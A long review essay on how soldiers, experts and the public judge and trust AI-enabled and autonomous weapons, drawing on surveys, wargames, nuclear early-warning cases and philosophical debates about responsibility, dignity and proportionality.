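Anderson and colleagues offered to repeat the survey with expert controllers, but no repeat appears to have been published. Later research on familiarity comes from other groups. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), in which Macdonald and Schneider took part, surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of autonomous cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. But the public has no experience of using such weapons, so the result is weak evidence about soldiers who do.

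Evidence from soldiers suggests that training alone may not be enough to make them trust and rely on automated systems. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes a gunnery exercise in which crews often reached qualifying scores but reported only low to moderate trust. Even after substantial training, they did many tasks by hand and were slow to use the automated features. This may have been reasonable, since the vehicles were early prototypes.

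### Measuring trust during exercises

A US Army laboratory has tried to measure soldiers' trust in AI weapons while they use them, rather than asking them to imagine a scenario. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The weapons were mainly small armed drones and four-legged robots with guns. Their degree of autonomy varied, and some were only potentially autonomous.

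| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard why failures had happened |
| Simulation | 26 | Fought with an armed drone and a four-legged robot in a virtual environment |
| Mock battles | 18 | Trained on new systems and used them with simulated munitions |
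| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18) or trained with an armed robot (6) |

At several events, soldiers filled in questionnaires before and after using the equipment, so researchers could follow changes in the same people. In the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon answered before training, after it, and after two levels of exercise. The laboratory also put cameras and audio recorders on soldiers' uniforms. In the simulation, it measured how much they relied on the weapons and what they said about them.

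The questionnaire asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier who looks out for them, on tasks such as staying hidden, giving covering fire and not shooting friendly troops. This comparison is closer to the choice that matters in combat than a general question about whether a machine seems reliable.

The live-fire event could have shown whether trust follows performance. The researchers assigned the 18 drone users to three groups, and the drone performed better for some groups than for others. If the soldiers' trust was well calibrated, those whose drone performed worst should have trusted it least by the end. But the exercise stopped when all three drones had broken, and the armed robot malfunctioned before anyone could fire live rounds at the targets.

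The published results are mostly about the questionnaire. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. One group concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, a second whether it was dangerous or negligent, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust were negatively related to it. The team concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, and attributed some of the problem to confusing questions. The paper reports no trust scores for the six events, and the team was still analysing the recordings in 2025.

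### What soldiers asked of the weapons

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, summarises four questionnaires from December 2023 to September 2024, with between 10 and 140 respondents each. Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify, target and attack without help. Like Lushenko's officers, the soldiers were more comfortable with non-lethal uses. They expected the weapons to make units more effective but did not see them as teammates.

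Safety was a recurring worry. Soldiers doubted the weapons would spare friendly troops and wanted an emergency stop. Some thought somebody would have to stay close to the weapons and watch them. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of slides from the same research, includes one piece of advice to engineers: "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Soldiers also said the controls should not be a burden, which may be hard to achieve if somebody has to watch the weapons constantly.

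Soldiers who were asked how accurately a weapon should tell friend from foe wrote at least 90%, and some wanted 100%, with no chance of friendly fire. Crewed aircraft have never met that standard. A soldier who accepts support from crewed aircraft but demands perfection from an automated weapon may be showing algorithm aversion.

Smaller groups, of 22 and 10 soldiers, said how high an AI's stated confidence would have to be before they acted on its output. Their answers averaged between 70% and 80%. If the stated confidence were accurate, a soldier who acted at 75% would be wrong one time in four, far more often than respondents to the first questionnaire would tolerate. The groups were very small, and some of the actions came well before any shot. But the gap may also mean that soldiers do not read a confidence figure as a chance of error. If so, displaying one could lead them to take risks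 they would reject if told the odds of error.

Before relying on a weapon, decision-makers wanted to try it themselves in varied and difficult conditions. They also valued reports from soldiers who had done so, and wanted test results from people with no stake in the outcome.

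## Crises, escalation and strategic decisions

Soldiers who test a weapon can learn how often it hits the right target, but not whether hitting that target is wise, because sinking the right boat during a standoff between two countries can still start a war.

Suppose a foreign patrol boat fires a machine gun near a destroyer. The destroyer's software correctly identifies the boat, and the rules of engagement allow the crew to sink it. On an invented scale, leaving the boat alone has an expected harm of 5, because it may go on to hurt sailors, while a war would do 10,000 units of harm. Sinking the boat makes sense only if it raises the chance of war by less than 0.05 percentage points. Software that recognises boats better would not change that figure. The rule that compares the expected harm of human and machine errors does not account for this risk, because a shot can start a war even when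 neither the human nor the machine has made an error.

Holding fire has risks too, since a boat that kills sailors could start the same war. Whoever decides has to guess how the other government will respond, and the software's record of recognising boats doesn't help with that.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation happens when a state does something it did not mean to do, for example because equipment malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but unknowingly crosses a line that matters to its enemy. Accurate software should make accidental escalation rarer, but it doesn't show commanders where the enemy's lines are. It could make inadvertent escalation more likely if commanders approve more shots because they trust its aim.

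### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame to examine how national-security experts would use an AI weapon in a crisis between the United States and China. In a wargame, players take on official roles and respond to a scenario as it develops. The latest version of the paper covers 214 players in 48 teams, with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and academia. The wargame appears to be the same one as Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, which ran from August 2023 to November 2024. Schneider had earlier helped to survey the strike controllers about drones.

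In the scenario, set in 2026, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near Taiwan. Chinese maritime militia boats keep manoeuvring dangerously close to them and have fired light weapons at a US helicopter. The American crews are overworked, and their existing defences cannot respond fast enough. Each team plays senior officials advising the president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

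The commander on the scene asks to use a new AI system that links the ships' defences, ranks targets and tells friend from foe. The system has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis. The AI can pick targets and fire at them, the AI can pick targets and a person can fire, or people can do both. Fully automatic use makes the ships 25–30% more effective in combat because they fire faster. Teams can also order the ships to hold fire, for instance until someone fires on them or the president approves.

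The researchers told teams, at random, that the system had assessed threats correctly in either 70–85% or 95–99% of tests. They also varied whether the crew had basic training or had practised thoroughly in stressful conditions.

In the second move, the president has chosen automatic fire, whatever the team recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer opens fire on militia boats and causes significant Chinese casualties. In the version some teams receive, China then calls for calm and pulls its boats back, while in the other it moves to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan.

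Neither the system's stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the human teams' choices. China's behaviour did affect the teams' response in the second move. In an earlier version of the study, with 107 players in 21 teams, stated accuracy seemed to affect choices, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

Lamparth and colleagues compare human teams with language models that played the same game. GPT-3.5 chose automatic fire more often than the human teams did, and GPT-4 more often used the system only to pick targets. They report only these comparisons, not the share of human teams that made each choice.

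The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy. The players decided in teams, so 214 players produced only 48 decisions, or about 24 for each level of accuracy. If roughly half the teams chose automatic fire, a difference between the two groups would have needed to be about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. Lushenko's conjoint experiment, in which more precise technologies were trusted more, had more than 800 ratings.

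A team's general attitude to force may also have mattered more than the details of the weapon. Teams that made an aggressive choice in the first move had a 94% probability of making another in the second, compared with 65% for teams that first chose to de-escalate. But the researchers counted all three ways of using the ships' defences as aggressive, even the one that left targeting and firing to people, so these figures are weak evidence about trust in the AI.

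### Why the stated accuracy may not have mattered

Teams had a good reason to treat the two versions alike if both would probably cause an accident. The scenario mentions hundreds of incidents in three days. If there were 300, with one judgement in each and independent errors, the system would do as follows:

| Stated accuracy | Expected errors in 300 incidents | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
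| 70% | 90 | Almost 100% |
| 85% | 45 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 15 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 3 | 95% |

To keep the chance of any error below 5%, the system would need an accuracy above 99.98%. Not every error would kill somebody, because some would be failures to notice a real attack. The briefing did not separate these missed attacks from mistaken attacks on harmless boats, which were much more likely to start a war.

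The teams may instead have neglected the number of errors, which should have mattered. Three errors are far less dangerous than 90, so a team that would choose automatic fire at either level accepts much more risk with the worse system. Without the shares for each setting, we can't tell whether the teams trusted the worse version too much or the better version too little. Schneider warns elsewhere that people tend to overestimate any new technology, and that in military AI this could raise international tensions and lead to critical errors.

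In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the Vox journalist Joshua Keating (2026) describes one such discussion from a later Hoover game in which he played. His team had a defence system that was 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, the team decided to use it but to require a human order before it fired. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and opened fire anyway, killing American personnel.

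The organisers of a wargame can write an accident into the script, so an accident in the game does not show that human approval fails to prevent them. In the game that Lamparth and colleagues describe, an accident happened no matter what the players had recommended. Still, Keating's team faced the possibility that a malfunction might bypass the person who is supposed to approve the shot, and any real commander would have to consider that too.

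### Automatic fire against incoming missiles

Navies have for decades accepted automatic fire in one kind of emergency, an attack by missiles that skim the sea. A ship may not detect such a missile until it is about 25 kilometres away. At the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 75 seconds, and at three times that speed, in about 25. In that time the crew would have to notice it, check that it was not a friendly aircraft, choose an interceptor and fire, perhaps for several missiles at once.

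The US Navy's Aegis system lets commanders make many of these decisions in advance, as Paul Scharre describes in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Crews program the ship with "doctrine statements", which specify the threats it may engage and how much of the engagement it may carry out alone. In manual mode, people direct each engagement. Two intermediate modes automate more of the preparation, but a person still has to act before the ship fires a missile. Only in Auto-Special mode can Aegis fire by itself at anything that meets the preset criteria, and the crew can still stop it.

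Auto-Special mostly moves human judgement to an earlier and calmer time. A captain can decide before a patrol that anything small, very fast and heading straight for the ship is a threat. This works because few harmless objects fit the description. A missile carries no crew, so a correct shot kills nobody, and by then the enemy has already attacked. The captain could lose the ship while waiting for human approval.

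Such criteria work poorly for militia boats. The boats carry people, and in the wargame those killed become heroes in China, where social media users call on the government to punish the United States. A boat that comes dangerously close may be attacking, trying to intimidate the Americans, or steering badly. Speed and direction don't distinguish these cases well, and the right response depends partly on what Washington wants from Beijing at the time. It is therefore consistent for experts to accept automatic fire against missiles but want a person to decide about boats, even if the software recognises both equally well.

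Preset limits still depend on someone having foreseen the situation. An aircraft with an unusual flight path can meet criteria that a captain wrote for missiles, and automation contributed to the Patriot batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. The danger grows the longer a weapon is active, as with smart anti-ship mines, which the Hoover Institution (2025) lists among the older weapons that can engage targets on their own. The political situation has much more time to change while a mine waits for days than while a crew turns on an air-defence mode for an hour.

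### Nuclear warning and launch

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes how he judged the alarm to be false and did not report an attack. Unusual sunlight through clouds had triggered the alarm. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

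Petrov made the right decision, but one case does not show how often human judgement is wrong. Another officer might have followed the protocol and passed the warning on, leaving his superiors to notice the mistake. The case is better evidence that an operator needs to know how little testing a system has had.

The machine's error rate is also very hard to establish. Engineers can use missile tests to check whether warning satellites detect a single launch, but no country has ever faced a large nuclear attack on which to test the rest of the system. False alarms are easier to count, but if they occur at random, a system would have to run for about 3,000 years without one before its owners could be 95% confident that the rate was below one per thousand years.

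How to respond to an alarm depends on the harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on the rate of false alarms. Suppose that a real attack happens on average once in a thousand years and a false alarm once in ten. If the system detects every attack, about one alarm in 101 is real. Launching immediately would then be better than waiting only if waiting during a real attack did more than 100 times as much harm as launching by mistake.

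In a severe crisis, the same alarm could be much more likely to be real. If the chance of an attack that day were 1%, and false alarms were no more frequent than usual, about 97% of alarms would be real. But nobody has a record from which to calculate that 1%, so it has to be estimated by judging what the enemy's leaders want and fear. An officer who believes war is imminent may take every ambiguous signal as proof of an attack.

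Some forces can wait because enough of their weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that doubt their weapons would survive to be more willing to take risks with automation. These countries might give warning software more influence, or automate part of the launch process, because they fear losing the chance to respond. Distrusting these systems would seem more dangerous to them, even though the systems would be no more reliable than in other countries.

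Horowitz and colleagues accept some nuclear automation. Rule-based software has worked in nuclear operations for decades, and they think better automation could process warnings faster, pass on leaders' orders accurately and give people more time to think. They are more concerned about software that makes a warning harder to understand, and about nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles, which an enemy might hack or operators might lose control of. In 2019 they considered machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control.

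AI has improved greatly since then, but the lack of data remains. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) explains that machine-learning systems need large amounts of data to learn patterns they can apply to new cases. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there are no data on fighting a nuclear war. It adds that a trustworthy system would have to withstand enemies who manipulate its inputs, which has historically been very difficult.

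A language model would have to learn about nuclear war mostly from what people have written about it. An article in War on the Rocks, a site about military affairs, suggests that strategists may now have a responsibility to write with this in mind. Wargames can also supply examples, but they record how people behave when they face no real threat of attack.

Few officials openly propose to let AI launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers cites a US defence law for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should keep control over them. Almost all the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also thought people should keep this control. These commitments do not settle how much influence software should have over the person who decides. On a Lawfare podcast, Keating asked what a human in the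 loop means if "the human is getting all their information from AI".

One answer is to give that person independent information, such as radar data that the warning software has not processed. This would help only if the person had time to look at it and the same disturbance did not cause errors in both sources.

Refusing AI altogether could also be dangerous. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that leaders who reject it as a tool for analysis would rely on narrower evidence, though it says human judgement should remain central. AI might help them explore many possible crises and see which postures leave more room for mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that warnings about nuclear AI generally rest on strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. Uncertainty can make leaders cautious as well as reckless. RUSI's case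 is strongest for analysis in peacetime, when people have months to question an odd result.

However, simulated crises can replace the missing record only if they resemble real ones. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players avoided war over several turns, although earlier studies had led the organisers to expect escalation.

### When the rival's AI is unknown

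Leaders in a crisis must also consider how much the other side relies on machines. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop games, held in early 2023, that tested this. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national-security experience. They advised Green State, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State.

The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received intelligence about how far Purple State had built AI into its military and government. The other knew that Purple State had AI but not how it used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple State's moves, which the organisers had scripted to become more violent over three rounds. They began with a diplomatic crisis, moved to limited strikes that killed four of Green State's military advisers, and ended with large conventional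 attacks and a nuclear threat.

| Players' choices | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest responses, round 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Mid-level responses, round 1 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Preferred targets | Data processing and decision-making | Weapons |
| Response to large attacks, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Players who did not understand Purple State's AI retaliated more forcefully, though without nuclear weapons, and argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". The two groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of their first response or in their estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

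This is interesting but weak evidence. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups. If they were independent and each used the usual 5% threshold, at least one would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time. Players in the same room also discussed the crisis together, so the 29 players' choices were not 29 independent observations.

CSIS concludes that the results contradict the view that AI inherently leads to escalation. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games can only show the effect of knowing about the rival's AI. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival without AI.

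In the discussions, experienced officials wanted to speak directly to Purple State's leaders, partly to correct any misreading by its software. They worried that its automated warning systems might mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack. Some also feared that cutting Purple State's communications would leave its algorithms with old information and make bad advice worse. Damaging an enemy's software might therefore be more dangerous than leaving it alone.

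CSIS thinks a false prediction of war is unlikely, since wars are rare and software that learns from past events should treat them as improbable. That holds only if designers build the software to account for this rarity. Doing so would also create the opposite problem, because a system that has learned that reconnaissance almost never precedes a war could miss a case in which it does.

### Puzzles, mysteries and fit

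The players mainly had to work out what Purple State intended, and no accuracy score for recognising tanks or boats would have helped them much. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues that reliability is the wrong test for software that does this kind of work. He is concerned with new command systems that combine previously separate sources of data and may also propose plans or predict what an enemy will do.

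He borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a puzzle: it has a right answer, more data can help find it, and engineers can retrain software that gets it wrong. What an enemy general will do next week is a mystery, and the general may not have decided yet.

Plans are even harder to judge as right or wrong, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data can succeed. An army that judged planning software by how often its plans succeeded could reward luck, or favour software that proposed only easy missions.

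Pfaff also objects that reliable software can make its users less careful. Citing work by John Zerilli and colleagues, he argues that people stop paying attention to a system that is nearly always right, and may lose the skills they need when it fails. On this view, improving the software without considering its users could make the headquarters as a whole perform worse.

He would instead ask how well people, software, data and procedures work together in a particular environment. He calls this "fit" and wants commanders and their staffs to assess its three parts in every decision cycle, the repeated process of observing, deciding, acting and reviewing the result. If fit declines over several cycles, their picture of the battlefield may be becoming less accurate.

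The last column of this table suggests how an army might turn each part into a measurement:

| Kind of fit | What it assesses | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system finds relevant information and shows it clearly, at an acceptable cost in effort | Share of enemy movements, confirmed later, that staff had seen on the display in time |
| Inferential | Whether people and software produce plausible explanations that suit the situation and guide action | Accuracy of forecasts that staff recorded before the event |
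| Adaptive | Whether the results support timely decisions and feedback improves the system | Number of cycles before staff abandon an explanation that new evidence contradicts |

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, even when no single forecast is clearly right or wrong. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose software gives an 80% chance of an enemy attack on ten occasions, and the enemy attacks on five of them. The software's score is 0.34. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so a commander would have been better off ignoring the software's confident predictions.

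This weakens Pfaff's contrast somewhat, since reliability can be measured for some of his mysteries if there are enough of them. But a war may not supply many comparable forecasts before the enemy changes its methods. Forecasts can also change the events they predict. If the software predicts an attack and the commander sends reinforcements, the enemy may stay put in response. The prediction will then be recorded as wrong, even though it may have been correct when the software made it.

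Inferential fit also has a weakness, because plausible explanations can be wrong. Language models are good at producing coherent explanations, and a staff might rate a well-written mistake highly for fit if it agrees with what the commander already believes. Exercises could test for this by feeding the headquarters false reports and measuring how long people and software take to reject them. This would be more informative than asking the staff whether the system's explanations made sense.

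The software must still be reliable, because a headquarters cannot reason well about an enemy's plans if its software keeps placing the enemy's tanks on the wrong side of a river. Pfaff accepts reliability as a test for that sort of task. An army would therefore need to separately test the parts of a system that handle tasks with right answers, then test the whole headquarters on problems that have no right answer.

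*Fighting with Data* (2026), Pfaff's longer study, concludes that an advantage in decision-making will come more from turning data into understanding under uncertainty than from processing more information. Pfaff compares this to a predator, which can miss some of its prey as long as it catches enough to survive. The comparison suits a brigade that can recover from a bad forecast and try again, but not nuclear warning, where a single mistake could leave nobody able to learn from it.

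## Responsibility and moral objections to machine decisions

Some people who prefer a human decision would object to a machine deciding whom to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than any soldier, so better tests and better-run headquarters would not satisfy them. They want someone to answer for a wrongful death and a person to weigh the decision to take a life. They also doubt that software can judge how many civilian deaths a target is worth. The rule that compares the expected harm of human and machine errors does not account for these objections.

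### Who answers for a wrongful death

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks the building the analyst was worried about and kills a family. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks who could be held responsible. The programmers could not foresee everything the weapon would do, and they may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose wrongly. The commander sent the weapon out but did not pick the building. The machine picked it, but punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so armies may not use such weapons. Philosophers call this problem a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias applied to learning machines in 2004.

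The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied in 2013 that people can be responsible without controlling the weapon's final decision. A commander who disregards the law and sends it into a crowded street is responsible for the result, as is a programmer who built it to ignore the law. Marcus Schulzke compares this to ordinary command, in which officers share responsibility for what soldiers do on their own initiative. He holds programmers and commanders responsible to the extent that they failed to do what was necessary to prevent the harm.

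These replies cover deaths caused by carelessness, but not the case in which everyone was careful and the weapon still killed the family. But human soldiers also make blameless mistakes, and few people conclude that armies should be forbidden to use soldiers. In their review of the debate in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka note that some philosophers doubt whether a just war requires someone to blame for every death.

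The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few if any civilian deaths from US drone strikes were honest mistakes that excuse the people who made them. They say that the military's organisation distorts what its members know, and that the killings often reflect relative disregard for civilians' safety. They blame the military as an institution as well as individuals. If they are right, having a human pilot does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a death. The responsibility gap for autonomous weapons also looks smaller, because the institution that bought, tested and deployed the weapon can be to blame even if no single officer is.

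Whether better laws could close the responsibility gap depends on why people want someone held responsible. A state could accept liability in advance for every civilian its autonomous weapons kill, and the victims' relatives would then receive compensation without proving fault. But people who want deserved punishment would still have nobody to punish, because no law can make a careful officer guilty.

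A commander who approves each strike recommended by decision-support software can fairly be held responsible only if she can assess the advice. An officer with ten seconds to decide and no access to the evidence would take the blame for a decision she hardly made. For this reason, *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2025) argues against treating such software as a passive tool. It recommends context-specific training and systems that help users judge how much to trust the advice.

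### Killing without anyone weighing the life

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that a decision to kill is unethical unless a person has deliberated about it. A soldier can see that an enemy is frightened or harmless and choose not to shoot, even when the law would allow it. A machine doesn't understand what death means, and its victim can't appeal to its humanity. On this view, an autonomous weapon treats a person as an object that meets certain criteria, which violates human dignity. The objection applies even when the weapon correctly identifies an enemy fighter, so better accuracy wouldn't resolve it.

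The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replies that it may make no difference to the victims whether a human or a machine kills them. Others object that "dignity" is too vague to decide the question, or that soldiers often deliberate far less humanely than the argument assumes.

The argument may also rule out too much, since people under artillery fire can't appeal to the gunner either. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, notes that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons, warned in 2024 that remote platforms "dehumanize" targets and reduce them "to data points". A drone with a human pilot is also a remote platform, so this objection is as much to distance as to autonomy.

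A narrower version of the argument avoids this difficulty. Someone who orders an artillery strike has at least decided that the people in a particular place should die, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon may have decided only that anyone who fits a description should die, without knowing who or where they are. This difference matters most when the weapon searches a large area for a long time, and it almost disappears when a captain switches on a missile defence for an hour.

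### Why proportionality is not a classification task

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that the legal test of proportionality, which forbids excessive civilian harm, requires human judgement. They reasoned that the test depends on what a reasonable commander would decide in circumstances that no programmer could fully anticipate.

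It is difficult to train software to judge whether a strike's expected harm to civilians is "excessive", partly because this judgement, unlike identifying a tank, has no right answer for the software to learn from. Two commanders may agree that a strike would probably kill four civilians and has a 70% chance of destroying a headquarters, and still disagree about whether to order it. The outcome would not prove either of them right. Engineers could train software on past decisions, but it would learn what commanders used to accept, including in decisions they made in anger.

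Schmitt answers that people can make the value judgement beforehand. They could set a cautious limit for each kind of target, perhaps no civilian deaths for a lorry and two for a rocket launcher. The weapon would then only have to estimate the civilian deaths and compare them with the limit, and testers can check such estimates.

But the military advantage of a strike can change faster than the limit on civilian deaths. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal at dawn, when an enemy column is approaching it, and very little at noon, when the column has crossed. A weapon that still applied the dawn limit at noon would kill civilians for almost no military gain. This argument supports having a person control the limits and update them often, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It also isn't a reason to reject software that estimates civilian deaths for a commander who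 then decides.

### The cost of refusing a more accurate weapon

The most serious reply to these objections is that heeding them could get innocent people killed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that autonomous weapons might eventually be better than soldiers at sparing civilians, because they don't have to shoot first to protect themselves, can carry more sensors, and feel no fear or anger.

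Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, human crews would hit the wrong target 80 times and autonomous weapons 40 times, and that each mistake would kill two civilians. An army that insisted on human crews would then kill 80 more civilians. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the families on the grounds that a person could be blamed for them.

This is a good argument against an absolute ban on more accurate weapons, but it doesn't show that responsibility is worthless. Someone might accept two or three extra mistakes in 1,000 attacks to keep a person answerable, but not 40. Keeping people answerable may also save lives, if officers take more care when they expect an investigation. And the lives saved by greater accuracy would be offset if autonomous weapons led to many more attacks, the danger that Shereshevsky sees in targeting software.

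Jai Galliott, an Australian defence scholar, goes further than Arkin. In an opinion piece supporting autonomous weapons, he wrote that "humans make mistakes and machines do not". Taken literally, this is false, as the Patriot batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft show. He added the condition that designers first eliminate human error from the weapons' design and programming, but no one knows how to do that.

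### What future Australian officers thought

Galliott later helped to run one of the largest military surveys on the subject. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports the answers of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were between 18 and 24, and 27% were women. Of the respondents, 45% were in the army, 33% in the air force and 22% in the navy. Their answers, like those of other cadets, are only partly expert evidence. But Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) consider the cadets' views especially important because their generation will be the first to deploy autonomous systems systematically.

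The cadets said how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission alongside "potentially lethal robots" at each of four levels of autonomy. Some of the figures below were calculated from others by subtraction or weighting.

| What the robot can do | Willing or somewhat willing | Uncertain | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator | about 94% | about 3% | 3.3% |
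| Some preprogrammed functions, under human control | about 87% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Use force in predefined areas by preprogrammed "decision making", without direct oversight | 51.7% | 16.6% | about 32% |
| Set and complete its own tasks anywhere, without human input, and learn from mistakes | Not reported | Not reported | about 47% |

Galliott and Wyatt say that a significant majority of cadets would refuse to deploy with the most autonomous robot, but their figures don't show a majority. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force. Galliott and Wyatt may have counted uncertain cadets as unwilling, since they do something similar when they describe almost 52% of army cadets as uncomfortable with the robot in the third row. Still, willingness fell sharply once the robot could use force without direct oversight.

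The fall alone does not show that the cadets objected on moral grounds. They did not learn how often each robot made mistakes, and many may have assumed that the more independent ones were more dangerous. The last robot also differs from the others in several ways at once, since it works anywhere, sets its own tasks and keeps learning.

Their reasons are more informative. The cadets rated how much 13 possible risks and 10 possible benefits influenced their willingness to deploy.

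| Risk or benefit | Rated "important" |
|---|---|
| Risk: inaccurate targeting and identification | over 86% |
| Risk: poor safety | 83% |
| Risk: loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Risk: problems of accountability | 59.4% |
| Risk: weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Benefit: less harm to own forces, allies and civilians | 83–89% |
| Benefit: lower costs | 26.5% |
| Benefit: less harm to enemy combatants | under 12% |

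The cadets rated accuracy and safety well ahead of accountability, but they did not dismiss accountability, which another 29.1% called somewhat important. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the cadets worried more about a robot going out of control than about who would answer for it, because officers have to think about accountability anyway. The ratings don't measure how the cadets would trade one concern against another, since they could call every risk important.

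The low figure for enemy combatants is relevant to the dignity argument, which is meant to protect enemy fighters as well as civilians. Cadets who care little about reducing harm to the enemy seem unlikely to reject a weapon because it kills enemies without deliberating. However, they may have valued human control because they wanted a person to decide which enemies die, even if they cared little about reducing the harm.

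In the survey, cadets also had to say who should be responsible if the robot in the third row made an error while operating according to the manufacturer's instructions (wording from Galliott and Wyatt, 2021, *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*). They ranked the possible parties from "most responsible" to "somewhat responsible". They could not answer that nobody was responsible, so the question could not show whether they believed in a responsibility gap.

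### How error risk, responsibility and dignity affected Americans' choices

Experiments with the public have separated these reasons more carefully. They show which objections persist when people learn that a machine is more accurate, but they are not evidence of what experts think.

In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-approved operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village. Participants chose between a drone whose human pilot selected the target and an autonomous drone that selected its own target. The researchers varied what they told participants about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

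| Stated risk of misidentification | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

Rosendorf and colleagues report the 7%, and the other shares are approximate values derived from their odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about ten times as high when it was somewhat safer for civilians as when the risks were equal. A larger safety advantage made no significant further difference.

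Beliefs about error explain much of the aversion, but not all of it. In a separate survey of 300 Americans who received no information about risk, participants guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55% of the time and the piloted one 37% of the time. Among participants who were given risk figures, about 87% still chose the human pilot when the risks were equal, and roughly a third did so even when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians. Some of that third may not have believed the figures, but the rest seem to have wanted a human to decide even knowing that more civilians were likely to die.

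Concern about responsibility did not appear to be why participants rejected the autonomous drone. The researchers told one group that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This did not significantly increase the share who chose the autonomous drone. Each group had only about 200 people, and a rough calculation from the reported result suggests that the true share with this information could be anywhere from about 10%, a small fall, to about 24%. The researchers repeated the test with a larger sample and again found no significant effect. Only 8 of the 216 participants who received no information about risk mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice. In another survey, 57% of 1,037 Americans thought legal accountability would be harder to establish with an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no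 less likely to choose one.

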